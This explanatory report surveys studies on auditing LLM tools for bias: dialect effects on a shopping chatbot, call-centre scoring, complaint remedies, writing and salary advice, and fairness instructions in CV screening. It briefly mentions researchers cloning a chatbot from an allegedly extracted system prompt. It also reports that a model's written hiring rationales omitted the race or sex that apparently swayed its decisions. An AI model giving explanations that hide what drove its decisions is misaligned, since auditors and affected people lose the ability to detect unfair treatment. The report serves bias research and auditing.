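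Comparing the test setup's results on unaltered applications with the tool's live decisions can reveal a mismatch the auditor never thought to look for, but not its cause. The model may have responded to signs of a test, the test prompt may have lacked something present in live use, or the provider may have updated the model since the live decisions. Comparing soon after those decisions makes an update less likely. Close agreement would show that the setup reproduces the tool's behaviour on unaltered applications. The model could still respond to signs of a test in the altered ones, and agreement wouldn't show that the tool is unbiased, because a faithful test would reproduce any bias in live use.

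## Auditing customer service and writing tools

Auditors can calculate selection rates by group only when a tool's use leads to a yes-or-no decision and each person's group is recorded. Customer service and writing tools often meet neither condition. A phone company's chat assistant replies to everyone who asks about a bill, so it rejects no one, though some customers may get a vague or wrong answer. The company usually doesn't know its customers' race or first language, and few people would welcome being asked during a complaint. A writing tool's immediate output is only text, so there is no yes-or-no decision to count at that stage.

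The auditor therefore has to measure the quality of the service each person receives. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, look for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system does not work equally well for different people. A customer who has to rephrase a question three times before the assistant understands it suffers such a harm, even if the fourth answer is perfect. Earlier audits of how LLMs handle dialect looked for stereotypes and condescension. A chatbot that was polite to everyone could pass those audits while repeatedly misunderstanding customers who speak certain dialects.

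Names are less useful here than in a CV test, because many customers never give one. But everyone writes in a dialect and style that can act as proxies for race, region, age or education. An auditor can run a paired test that keeps the customer's request the same and changes only its wording.

### Questions in different dialects

Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 30 example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They kept each question in standard American English and used a program that applies linguists' rules to rewrite it in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made three more copies of each version: one in lower case, one that also lacked punctuation, and one that also contained typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts in the Amazon app by hand.

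The researchers marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. They marked it as incorrect if it contained a false statement or, for a question about a particular product, did not point to relevant text on the product's page. Compared with questions in standard English, those in Indian or Singaporean English received significantly more unsure answers, and those in either of these dialects or African American English received significantly more incorrect ones. Typing errors made the results worse. In one answer, Rufus interpreted "Olde TVs", a misspelling of OLED TVs, as sets with a vintage look.

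Much of the problem came from questions that left out the verb "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus gave an incorrect answer to 6 of the 108 prompts that contained the verb (6%). It failed on 25 of the 36 that didn't (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering. These 144 prompts were versions of only six questions, so the rates could be quite different for other products. Even so, the result gives Amazon something specific to fix. Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus to handle the missing verb, but as outsiders they couldn't try this.

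The program's output only approximates how people write. It made few changes for Chicano English and left many prompts identical to the standard version, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect is weak evidence that Rufus serves its speakers well. For Appalachian English, the program sometimes made so many changes that the researchers discarded the output and generated it again. They also point out that such a test can show bias against text written in a dialect, but not against the people who speak it. Real speakers may write differently when they shop online. The best test questions would come from speakers of each dialect, if the auditor can afford to recruit them.

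A company that audits its own chatbot can submit thousands of prompts automatically. An outside auditor without that access may build a copy instead. Harvey and colleagues made a copy of Amazon's chatbot, Rufus, by giving GPT-4o-mini instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from it. Given the same prompt, the copy and Rufus matched more than 90% of the time in whether they gave an unsure answer. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check for incorrect answers.

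### Group gaps and inconsistent decisions

Some service tools do make yes-or-no decisions, including some about staff. Call centre supervisors traditionally review fewer than 5% of calls, whereas an LLM can answer a checklist of questions about every call, such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 LLMs on this task with 3,000 real transcripts. The three researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres.

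The researchers changed one detail of a transcript, such as the agent's name, or added background information about the agent or the customer. They then calculated the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's yes-or-no answer changed. Averaged over all the details they varied, flip rates ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least.

| Detail that varied | Average flip rate across the 18 models |
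|---|---|
| Agent's ethnicity, signalled by name only | 6.0% |
| Agent's ethnicity, signalled by name and phrases such as "Gracias" | 9.7% |
| Agent's religion, signalled by name only | 6.3% |
| Agent's religion, signalled by name and phrases such as "Inshallah" | 9.2% |
| Agent's sex, signalled by name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Agent's scores in earlier reviews | 9.0% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
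| Notes from the agent's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The coaching notes changed more answers than any signal of identity. If a supervisor's earlier notes were biased, giving them to the model could carry that bias into the next assessment. A call centre can avoid this by leaving the notes out.

Some flips would have happened anyway, because an LLM's answers vary between runs. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured this by submitting unchanged transcripts several times. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the flip rate was 5.4% when a detail changed and 1.3% when nothing did, so most of its flips were reactions to the changes. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.9% and 9.0%, so most of its flips were random.

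A flip rate also doesn't show which group the changes favor. If changing a man's name to a woman's turns 3% of answers from yes to no and another 3% from no to yes, the flip rate is 6%, but women do no worse than men on average. The researchers describe their results as systematic disparities, but the flip rates show only that irrelevant details affect the scores, not that any group of agents gets lower scores.

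Suppose a phone company tests two tools that decide whether to credit a customer's account. It submits 1,000 complaints to each tool, once in a formal style and once in an informal one.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for both versions | 60 | 60 |
| Credit for the formal version only | 40 | 21 |
| Credit for the informal version only | 0 | 19 |
| Credit for neither version | 900 | 900 |
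| Gap between the styles | 4.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Complaints with different decisions | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Tool 1 has a group disparity, because informal writers lose 40 credits and gain none. Tool 2 makes just as many inconsistent decisions, but they are arbitrary and favour the two styles almost equally. An audit that reported only the gap would pass Tool 2, even though 40 customers would get a credit or not depending on how they wrote. The flip rate is the same for both tools, so reporting it alone would not distinguish them.

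Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured both quantities and got results that look much more like Tool 2's. The study used US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two LLMs, instructed to preserve every fact, independently rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy, such as correcting a record, and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single answer. The third, Jev, returned a probability for each option, and Priest counted it as awarding a payment when the probability for payment passed a cut-off.

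In the final test of 1,000 complaints, styles typical of older, college-educated and better-off writers got slightly more generous remedies. The gaps were tiny. The largest difference in payments was 0.47 percentage points, in GPT-4o-mini's decisions on college and high-school styles, for an impact ratio of 0.95. Individual complaints fared less well:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
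| Versions that received a payment | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match each LLM |
| Chance that two versions of one complaint got different decisions on payment | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints for which the 36 versions did not all get the same decision | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

The chance of different decisions is only 3.8% partly because most complaints had little prospect of a payment in any style. For two versions picked at random, the chance that the first gets a payment and the second doesn't is half of 3.8%, or 1.9%. The first gets a payment 8.6% of the time. So if GPT-4o-mini awards a payment for one version, the chance that it would refuse another version of the same complaint is 1.9 ÷ 8.6, or about 22%. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-5-mini.

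Little of this inconsistency followed the writer's apparent group. Two LLMs had each rewritten every complaint, so Priest could compare versions in the same style as well as versions in different styles. Jev's probabilities shifted by an average of 9.1 percentage points between versions in the same style and 9.2 points between versions in different styles. When Jev scored an identical text twice, they shifted by 2.1 points. In a fuller analysis of the probability Jev gave to a payment, style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, while differences between the two rewriting LLMs accounted for 47%.

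The systems would also have shown small gaps if they had ignored the complaints altogether. Priest ruled this out with a positive control, a change that ought to affect the decision. One edit added a documented error by the bank that had cost the customer money. Another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. The gap in remedies between these edits was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest style gap in the same system. An auditor can run a similar check with a few dozen complaints.

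Asking a model to guess who wrote a complaint is a useful check when an audit varies names, but it can miss the effects of writing style. GPT-4o-mini attributed 96% of the versions to a young person and 92% to a college graduate, yet its decisions still varied with style, so a failed guess does not show that style has no effect.

The study has no record of which complaints deserved a payment, so it cannot show which of two conflicting decisions was right. The prompt also included the figure that banks pay in about 3% of cases, and the results might differ without it. The 36 styles are LLM imitations of how groups write, so real complaints from older or poorer customers could produce larger or smaller gaps.

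### Measuring drafts and advice

When a tool writes text instead of making decisions, the auditor has to find something in the text to count. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) did this for 427 real chatbot requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", collective words such as "we", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed hedges and tag questions, replaced "we" with "I" and used more neutral adjectives.

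The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Requests with the women-associated features generally produced text with shorter words and a lower reading level. The effect was clearest in emails and job applications, and weak in the 27 resignation letters. The paper's abstract also describes the responses as shorter, but this held mainly for GPT-4's emails.

To measure formality, Van Koevering and Field used a standard formula based on word types. Let N be the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and V the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections:

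formality = (N − V + 100) ÷ 2

GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for formality when the request had women-associated features and 63.1 when it had men-associated ones. Replacing about three words in every hundred would produce the same 2.9-point difference, for example by writing "after completion of the review" instead of "after we finish reviewing". A reader might not notice this in a single email. The less formal email is also not clearly worse, since plain language is often an advantage at work.

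To find out how readers might judge the writers, Van Koevering and Field showed GPT-4 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, 105 in all. It rated the writers equally competent in 67 pairs. It rated the writer of the men-associated version more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women-associated version more competent in 11, and two answers were unusable. This suggests that some of the differences could matter to a reader, but an LLM's ratings of its own drafts are a poor substitute for a recruiter's judgment. The researchers treat the result as preliminary.

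The models may have just copied the style of the request. The researchers doubt this, partly because the formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the emails differed for many reasons, and the difference between women- and men-associated requests may also explain only a few percent of the variation. Politeness is better evidence against copying, because it was far more common in the women-associated requests but no more common in the responses to them.

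A test based on names would have missed the effect of phrasing. In a further experiment, the researchers added "Sign off as" and a typically male or female name to each request. The name made no significant difference to length, complexity or the use of the four features, while the phrasing had about the same effect as before.

Advice is easier to compare when it contains a number. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs what salary a user should request in a negotiation and changed the identity stated in the prompt. In one example, OpenAI's o3 advised an experienced medical specialist in Denver to ask for $400,000 if the user was a man and $280,000 if the user was a woman. The stated identity had almost no effect on the models' scores in a multiple-choice knowledge test, so an auditor who relied on that test would have missed the bias in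 the advice.

One pair of answers could differ by chance, so an auditor should repeat the question. Suppose an HR department offers staff a career assistant. In 100 runs for each sex, the assistant recommends an average salary of $71,000 to men and $68,000 to women, with a standard deviation of $6,000 in both sets. The standard error of the difference is √(6,000² ÷ 100 + 6,000² ÷ 100), or about $850. The $3,000 gap is about 3.5 times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

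Performance reviews need yet another measure. Van Koevering and Field cite earlier research by Wan and colleagues, who found that LLM-written reference letters described people with popular men's names as more active and more capable of leadership than those with women's names. An auditor can give the tool the same notes under different names and count the words that describe leading or helping. Each of these measures captures only part of what matters to the people concerned:

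| Measure | How to obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the words | Whether the extra words add anything useful |
| Formality and reading level | Apply a formula based on word types, or on word and sentence length | Whether the tone suits the recipient, and whether the content is right |
| Words about leading or helping | Count words from a list prepared in advance | Context, such as "failed to lead the team" |
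| Correctness | Compare the answer with the product page, policy or account | The time and effort a customer needed to get it |
| Recommended sum | Extract the number and average it over many runs | The advice around it, such as a warning not to seem greedy |
| Human ratings | Have several people rate the texts without knowing which group each is from | Differences too small for raters to notice; raters may also share the tool's bias |

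Human ratings are the most direct way to find out how a text comes across, but raters often disagree. When Van Koevering and Field had three people judge how realistic the study's rewritten requests looked, agreement was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An auditor should use several raters and report how much they agreed, because an average of conflicting ratings can look more certain than it is.

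### Rewrites that change more than the style

An auditor can change the name on a CV without touching the rest of the text, but changing someone's writing style means altering most of the sentences, which may also alter the facts. If the rewritten complaint omits the date on which the bank promised a refund and the tool then refuses the refund, it may be responding to the missing date rather than to the style.

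In the study by Van Koevering and Field, one request asked for an improved cover letter for a sailing instructor. GPT-4's women-associated version also asked for the letter to be more engaging and to bring out "her passion for the water", which added a wish the user never expressed and revealed the instructor's sex. The men-associated version did neither. In a check of 60 rewrites, most human raters judged that 57 still asked for the same task, but a rewrite can do that and still change details. Raters also found the women-associated requests less realistic, scoring them 3.35 out of 5 against 4.33 for the men-associated ones. The models may have been reacting partly to an exaggerated style that few women use.

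Harvey and colleagues criticise a similar fault in a published set of tweets that other researchers had used to test whether LLMs judge speakers of African American English more harshly. The set pairs each tweet with a "translation" into standard English by paid online workers. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation, so a model that judged the original author more harshly might have been reacting to the swearing.

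Priest had two other LLMs compare the rewritten complaints with the originals and flag any change that could affect the remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Each model had caught at least 98% of the deliberate changes in the positive control, so they could detect an added bank error or a changed account of who was to blame. They were much less reliable on subtle questions, such as whether "the clerk told me" and "I understood from the clerk" make the same claim.

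Altered facts do not seem to explain most of the inconsistency. Among the complaints in this check, GPT-4o-mini made different payment decisions for two versions of the same complaint 5.0% of the time. When Priest excluded every version that either LLM had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed, the figure fell only to 4.7%. For Jev it fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but that estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be larger. Changes that neither LLM noticed could still explain some of the remaining inconsistency.

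Mayilvaghanan and colleagues filtered their transcripts before testing them. An LLM rejected 20% of the rewrites that signalled ethnicity or religion because they had changed the transcript's meaning, and the researchers had these redone. In a later check, people judged that at least 98% of the remaining transcripts had kept their meaning. Without the filter, part of the apparent bias could have come from faulty rewrites.

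The phone company can reduce the problem by making small changes by a fixed rule, such as leaving out "is" or adding two typing errors. If it needs a fuller rewrite, a simple program can check that the amounts and dates match, and an employee can read the pairs in which the decision changed. The company should also write a second informal version. If decisions differ as often between the two informal versions as between a formal and an informal one, the tool is sensitive to wording in general, and the audit has found no evidence that it treats informal writers differently.

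### Prompt changes and other corrections

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the prompts of eight of their 18 call-centre models. The flip rate rose by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and fell for the other seven, by between 1.3 points (Llama-3.2-3B) and 4.2 points (Llama 4 Maverick). Llama-3.2-3B, which improved least of the seven, had the highest flip rate of all 18 models, at 13.0%. The instruction made most models somewhat more consistent, but a lower flip rate doesn't show that any group gets fairer scores. A model that answered "yes" to every question would never flip, so a call centre should also compare the model's answers with those of human reviewers before and after it changes the prompt.

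Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, used a more specific instruction. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B mark answers from 1 to 10 for correctness, and told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, informal language or non-standard English. The researchers had written good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and then made three versions of each answer with the same content but a different style. In the essays, both models lowered their marks for all three:

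| Change to the essay | Average loss of marks, Llama | Average loss of marks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Errors in grammar and spelling | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The only significant penalty in mathematics and programming was the 0.40 marks Qwen deducted from mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. A model can check that x = 4 however the student explains it, but style can influence the mark more when the model has to judge an argument. Part of the penalty for slang may have been deserved, because slang can make an argument less precise. The study's human scores can't show whether it was, because they cover the content of each question's answer, not each version separately.

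Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions failed to prevent the bias, which is true for these essays. But every prompt contained the instruction, so the size of the penalty without it is unknown. The instruction might have halved the penalty or made no difference. An employer that uses an LLM to mark training exercises can test this by marking the same answers with and without the instruction. Until there is a correction that works, the researchers suggest considering automated marking only for subjects with objectively right answers.

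Priest instead changed the input by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in a plain, neutral and polite style. The decision system then read only the rewritten version. This added one query about the same size as the decision query. On a sample of 500 complaints, the gap in GPT-4o-mini's payments between complaints in college and high-school styles fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the gap between high and low socioeconomic status fell from 0.80 to 0.42. On the full scale of remedies, the two gaps shrank by 94% and 87%, although a repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm this. The system still responded almost as strongly to facts that should affect the outcome.

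The same rewriting changed Jev from slightly favouring older and college-educated styles to favouring younger and high-school ones by nearly the same amount. The rewrites had kept some of the original vocabulary, so the styles were still distinguishable. A company that tested the correction on one system and installed it on another could therefore reverse a disparity while believing the disparity was gone.

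Rewriting complaints in one style also did little to make decisions more consistent, perhaps because it was just another change of wording. When Priest had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles and took a majority vote, the probability of different decisions on payment fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance. For Jev it fell from 2.3% to 1.9%. The vote also tripled the number of queries.

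Van Koevering and Field suggest rewriting users' requests in a similar way or adding an instruction to the prompt, but they did not test whether either would remove the differences between drafts. They object to asking women to write more directly because that puts the burden on the user. They did test changing a small Llama model's internal activations while it wrote. A small change towards the women-associated style produced coherent text with more hedges, but larger changes in either direction made the text incoherent. The experiment shows that the activations influence style, but not that changing them could give all users equally good drafts.

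Standardising a complaint can also remove information the company needs. Priest's rewritten complaints were more formal and less emotional, but a customer's distress can be a sign of vulnerability, which some regulators expect firms to recognise. Priest therefore recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for human review. A company could also refer uncertain cases to its staff. Priest simulated this with the 20% of complaints about which Jev was least certain and found no detectable difference in how often complaints in each of the 36 styles were referred, though the test could have missed a small one.

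## Adding fairness instructions to the prompt

If a paired test shows that an LLM's answers change with the name, the quickest correction is to tell it in the prompt to ignore names. Customers who use Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini over the internet have no access to the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output), so the prompt is one of the few things they can change, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out.

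### Kinds of instruction

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four fairness instructions, each of a different kind.

| Kind | Example | What else it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | "it's illegal to discriminate against applicants based on gender, race, or pregnancy" | Not to be biased against political views |
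| Appeal to importance | "It is really really important to us" that demographic traits do not influence the decision | That favouring disadvantaged groups is also forbidden, and that either kind of bias would bring legal trouble |
| Request to check assumptions | "Always double-check your assessment for hidden assumptions" | To ask whether a requirement the applicant lacks is truly necessary |
| Statement of principles | "A fair system gives every candidate a real chance to succeed" | To rely on evidence relevant to the job; the full text runs to more than 200 words |

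A legal reminder doesn't specify whether favouring Black applicants counts as discrimination, which leaves the model room to interpret it either way. The appeal to importance makes clear that it does, and the statement of principles also warns that an LLM with good intentions may consistently favour one group.

### Early tests on short descriptions

The appeal to importance comes from Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They worked at Anthropic and tested its model Claude 2.0. An LLM helped them write 70 questions about decisions such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a visa, each with a paragraph about the person. Nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 versions. For each one, the researchers recorded the probability p that the model would answer "yes" and converted it to log-odds:

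log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

discrimination score = log-odds for the group − log-odds for a white man aged 60

If the man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the other group has a 73% chance, and a score of 0.15 means it has about a 54% chance. Without a fairness instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60.

Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the end of each question. Two of the most effective were the appeal to importance and an instruction that attributed the personal details to a technical quirk and asked the model to imagine a profile without them. Both brought the average score down to about 0.15. The new decisions correlated at about 92% with the old ones, so the model still largely separated strong cases from weak ones. However, the correlation would not show whether the model had become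 stricter with everyone.

This is good evidence for one model from 2023 and for short descriptions, most of which stated race and sex outright. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as CVs might change the result. They also found that the score varied about as much with the style in which the question was written as with the fairness instruction used.

Karvonen and Marks cite a second study as evidence that fairness instructions work in simple tests, but its main experiments did not use such an instruction. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 CVs from a public collection and tested each with four names, typical of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether each CV suited a job category, and found no significant difference by race or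 sex. Karvonen and Marks cite a shorter version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models* (2023), whose abstract reports the same result and does not mention a fairness instruction.

The study instead suggests that a simple test may find little bias even without a fairness instruction. It was also too small to rule out modest gaps. For Claude 2, the differences were 3 to 4 percentage points by race and 2 to 6 by sex, depending on the job category, and none was significant. Other details had much larger effects. Adding a sentence about being pregnant changed Claude 2's approval rate by 11 to 26 points.

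### Adding the details of a real employer

Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would use. They took the 120 CVs for IT jobs from the same collection, dropped nine very long ones, and again made four versions of each of the remaining 111. The prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and to answer only yes or no. They ran every model with each of the four instructions separately and averaged the results.

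In the simple setting, the prompt contained little beyond the instruction and the CV. In the realistic setting, it said that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and included the description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gaps below are the acceptance rate for Black applicants minus the rate for white applicants, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Accepted, simple prompt | Gap, Meta details | Accepted, Meta details |
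|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 87% | 11.6 | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 86% | 10.3 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 84% | 8.9 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 80% | 8.4 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 75% | 6.6 | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 93% | 3.8 | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 80% |

Every prompt contained a fairness instruction, but with the Meta details, all seven models still favoured Black applicants. Most also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even in the simple setting, so the instructions had not removed every bias there.

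Part of the increase arose because the Meta details made every model more selective. When a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. Log-odds allow a rough correction for this. If Mistral's racial gap in log-odds had stayed the same, the lower acceptance rate alone would have widened the gap in acceptance rates from 1.9 points to about 4. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the company details did more than make the model stricter.

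Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the same direction as with Meta when they used text from Palantir's careers page and a job in Texas. With General Motors as the employer and a demand for exceptional candidates, the four open models (Mistral and the three Gemmas) favoured Black applicants by 2.5 to 5.7 points on average.

The averages hide large differences between instructions. The next table shows the racial gap with the Meta details for each one.

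| Model | Legal reminder | Appeal to importance | Check assumptions | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

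Each kind of instruction produced the smallest gap for at least one model. The appeal to importance looks very effective on Mistral but was among the worst on Gemini. An employer can't simply copy the best instruction from the table, because many of the differences could be due to chance. Each figure is based on roughly 220 pairs, so if the name changed the decision in 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

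The experiment was also narrower than its conclusion suggests. It covered one occupation, two races and two sexes, and the prompts had no detailed job description. More importantly, Karvonen and Marks report no results without a fairness instruction. Their data show that substantial bias can remain despite an instruction, but not whether the instruction reduced it, increased it or had no effect. Without that comparison, the low figures in the simple setting can't be attributed to the instructions either.

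### Asking for reasons before the decision

Karvonen and Marks next had the commercial models write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. In another version, they also told the models that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, and instructed them to accept roughly the top 10%. Each cell below gives the racial gap in points, followed by the share of applicants accepted.

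| Model | Meta details, yes or no only | Meta details with reasoning | Reasoning and top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 (49%) | 0.2 (87%) | 7.2 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 (59%) | 3.8 (80%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Claude | 8.9 (68%) | 2.7 (84%) | 7.7 (62%) |

According to the paper, the bias disappears with reasoning and returns with the demand for top candidates. This is accurate for Gemini, but the Claude figures are hard to compare because the first column is for Claude Sonnet 4 and the other two are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

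GPT-4o's bias hardly changed. Its racial gap in log-odds was about 0.27 with a yes-or-no answer alone, 0.24 with reasoning and 0.29 with the demand for top candidates. The prompts mainly changed how many people it accepted. An employer that saw the gap in acceptance rates fall from 6.6 to 3.8 points might conclude that reasoning had made GPT-4o fairer, when the model had mainly become more lenient. If the employer later raised its standards, much of the gap could return.

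None of the models followed the top-10% rule closely. GPT-4o accepted twice as many applicants as the prompt allowed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about six times as many.

### What the written reasons leave out

A biased model's explanations may not reveal its bias, though many auditors would like to find conclusive evidence there, such as "she may leave to have children." Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased models for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor.

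They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at greater length before it answers. In a version of the Meta prompt with 20 interview places for more than 200 applicants, its acceptance rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and in none of these cases did the written reasoning acknowledge either trait.

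One of the 63 CVs described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. The model accepted the CV when the name on it was Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the "core IT skills are transferable" from government work. It rejected the same CV when the name was Todd Baker, partly for a "lack of modern tech company experience". Both explanations mentioned the military background and the CV's dated format, and either would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

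Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and the explanations for those would not have left anything out. But chance is unlikely to account for a gap of 10 to 11 points, so at least some of the explanations probably omitted something that influenced the decision.

An openly discriminatory reason is evidence of a problem, but a neutral reason doesn't show that the decision was fair. Auditors can also compare explanations in pairs and count how often the model treats the same fact as a strength under one name and a weakness under another. That count could show how a bias works, but the decisions are still the best evidence that the bias exists.

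### Instructions that mention diversity

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) compared results with and without a fairness instruction. They gave seven models 120 CVs and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The instruction told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The researchers also tried asking for reasons, both with and without the instruction.

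Without either change, the models generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but most suggested lower pay for them than for men. Neither the instruction nor the request for reasons reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, whereas in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, reasoning made Gemini and GPT-4o more lenient. An employer therefore can't assume that reasoning will either raise or lower acceptance rates.

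Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias as 1 minus the p-value, averaged over the pairs of genders they compared. This score is a poor measure of the size of the bias and less informative than the p-values themselves, because a p-value of 0.001 scores 0.999 and any smaller one scores almost the same. With the diversity instruction, the hiring difference between genders became more statistically significant in 11 of the 13 comparisons. For GPT-3.5, with typically male and female names, the p-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The number of queries was about the same, so the instruction probably widened the gap, although a change in the overall hiring rate could also have lowered the p-value.

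The instruction worked best on pay, the only question on which the models favoured men. The phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" may have pushed the models towards favouring women, which would narrow the pay gap and widen the hiring gap, but the study did not test this explanation. Its models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Even so, an employer that wants neutral decisions has good reason to leave its diversity policy out of the instruction.

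Employers sometimes describe a fair-minded recruiter in the prompt instead of instructing the model to be fair. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries both as a recruiter with no training in avoiding bias and as a senior expert with formal ethics or fairness training. They used 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

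On a subset of 300 CVs, the researchers separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate detectably in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Masculine wording raised it in all four models in both roles. Describing fairness training in the prompt may make a model less responsive to names without reducing its response to proxies for gender, such as masculine wording. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the expert was also described as having more experience and using more structured methods.

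### Newer models and instructions that helped

Some instructions have helped. Keita and colleagues cite work by Glazko and colleagues in which a version of GPT customised with diversity principles showed less bias against disabled applicants when ranking CVs. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that a fairness instruction made most of the call-centre models they tested somewhat more consistent. Jadhav and colleagues also used a fairness instruction in their essay-marking experiment, but could not show whether it helped.

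Some newer models may have little bias for an instruction to remove. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex with GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, even without a fairness instruction. Their prompts named a real employer, job title and location but did not describe the company's culture, and adding such a description might still change the result.

Employers that test an instruction also need to choose the test carefully. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), ten frontier models had an average bias of only 0.04 on the questions that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, compared with 0.39 on a hiring test. An employer that tried an instruction on the 2023 questions would probably get a nearly perfect result with or without it.

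### Why instructions may fail

Meta's text included phrases about hiring people from all backgrounds, which the models might have taken as a request to favour minorities. To test this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the section with those phrases and ran the commercial models again. The bias remained about the same size, so the phrases were not the main cause.

Ambiguous wording also explains little of the remaining racial gaps. Averaged over the seven models, the two instructions that explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups left gaps of 6.4 and 8.5 points, while the other two left gaps of 7.7 and 7.0 points.

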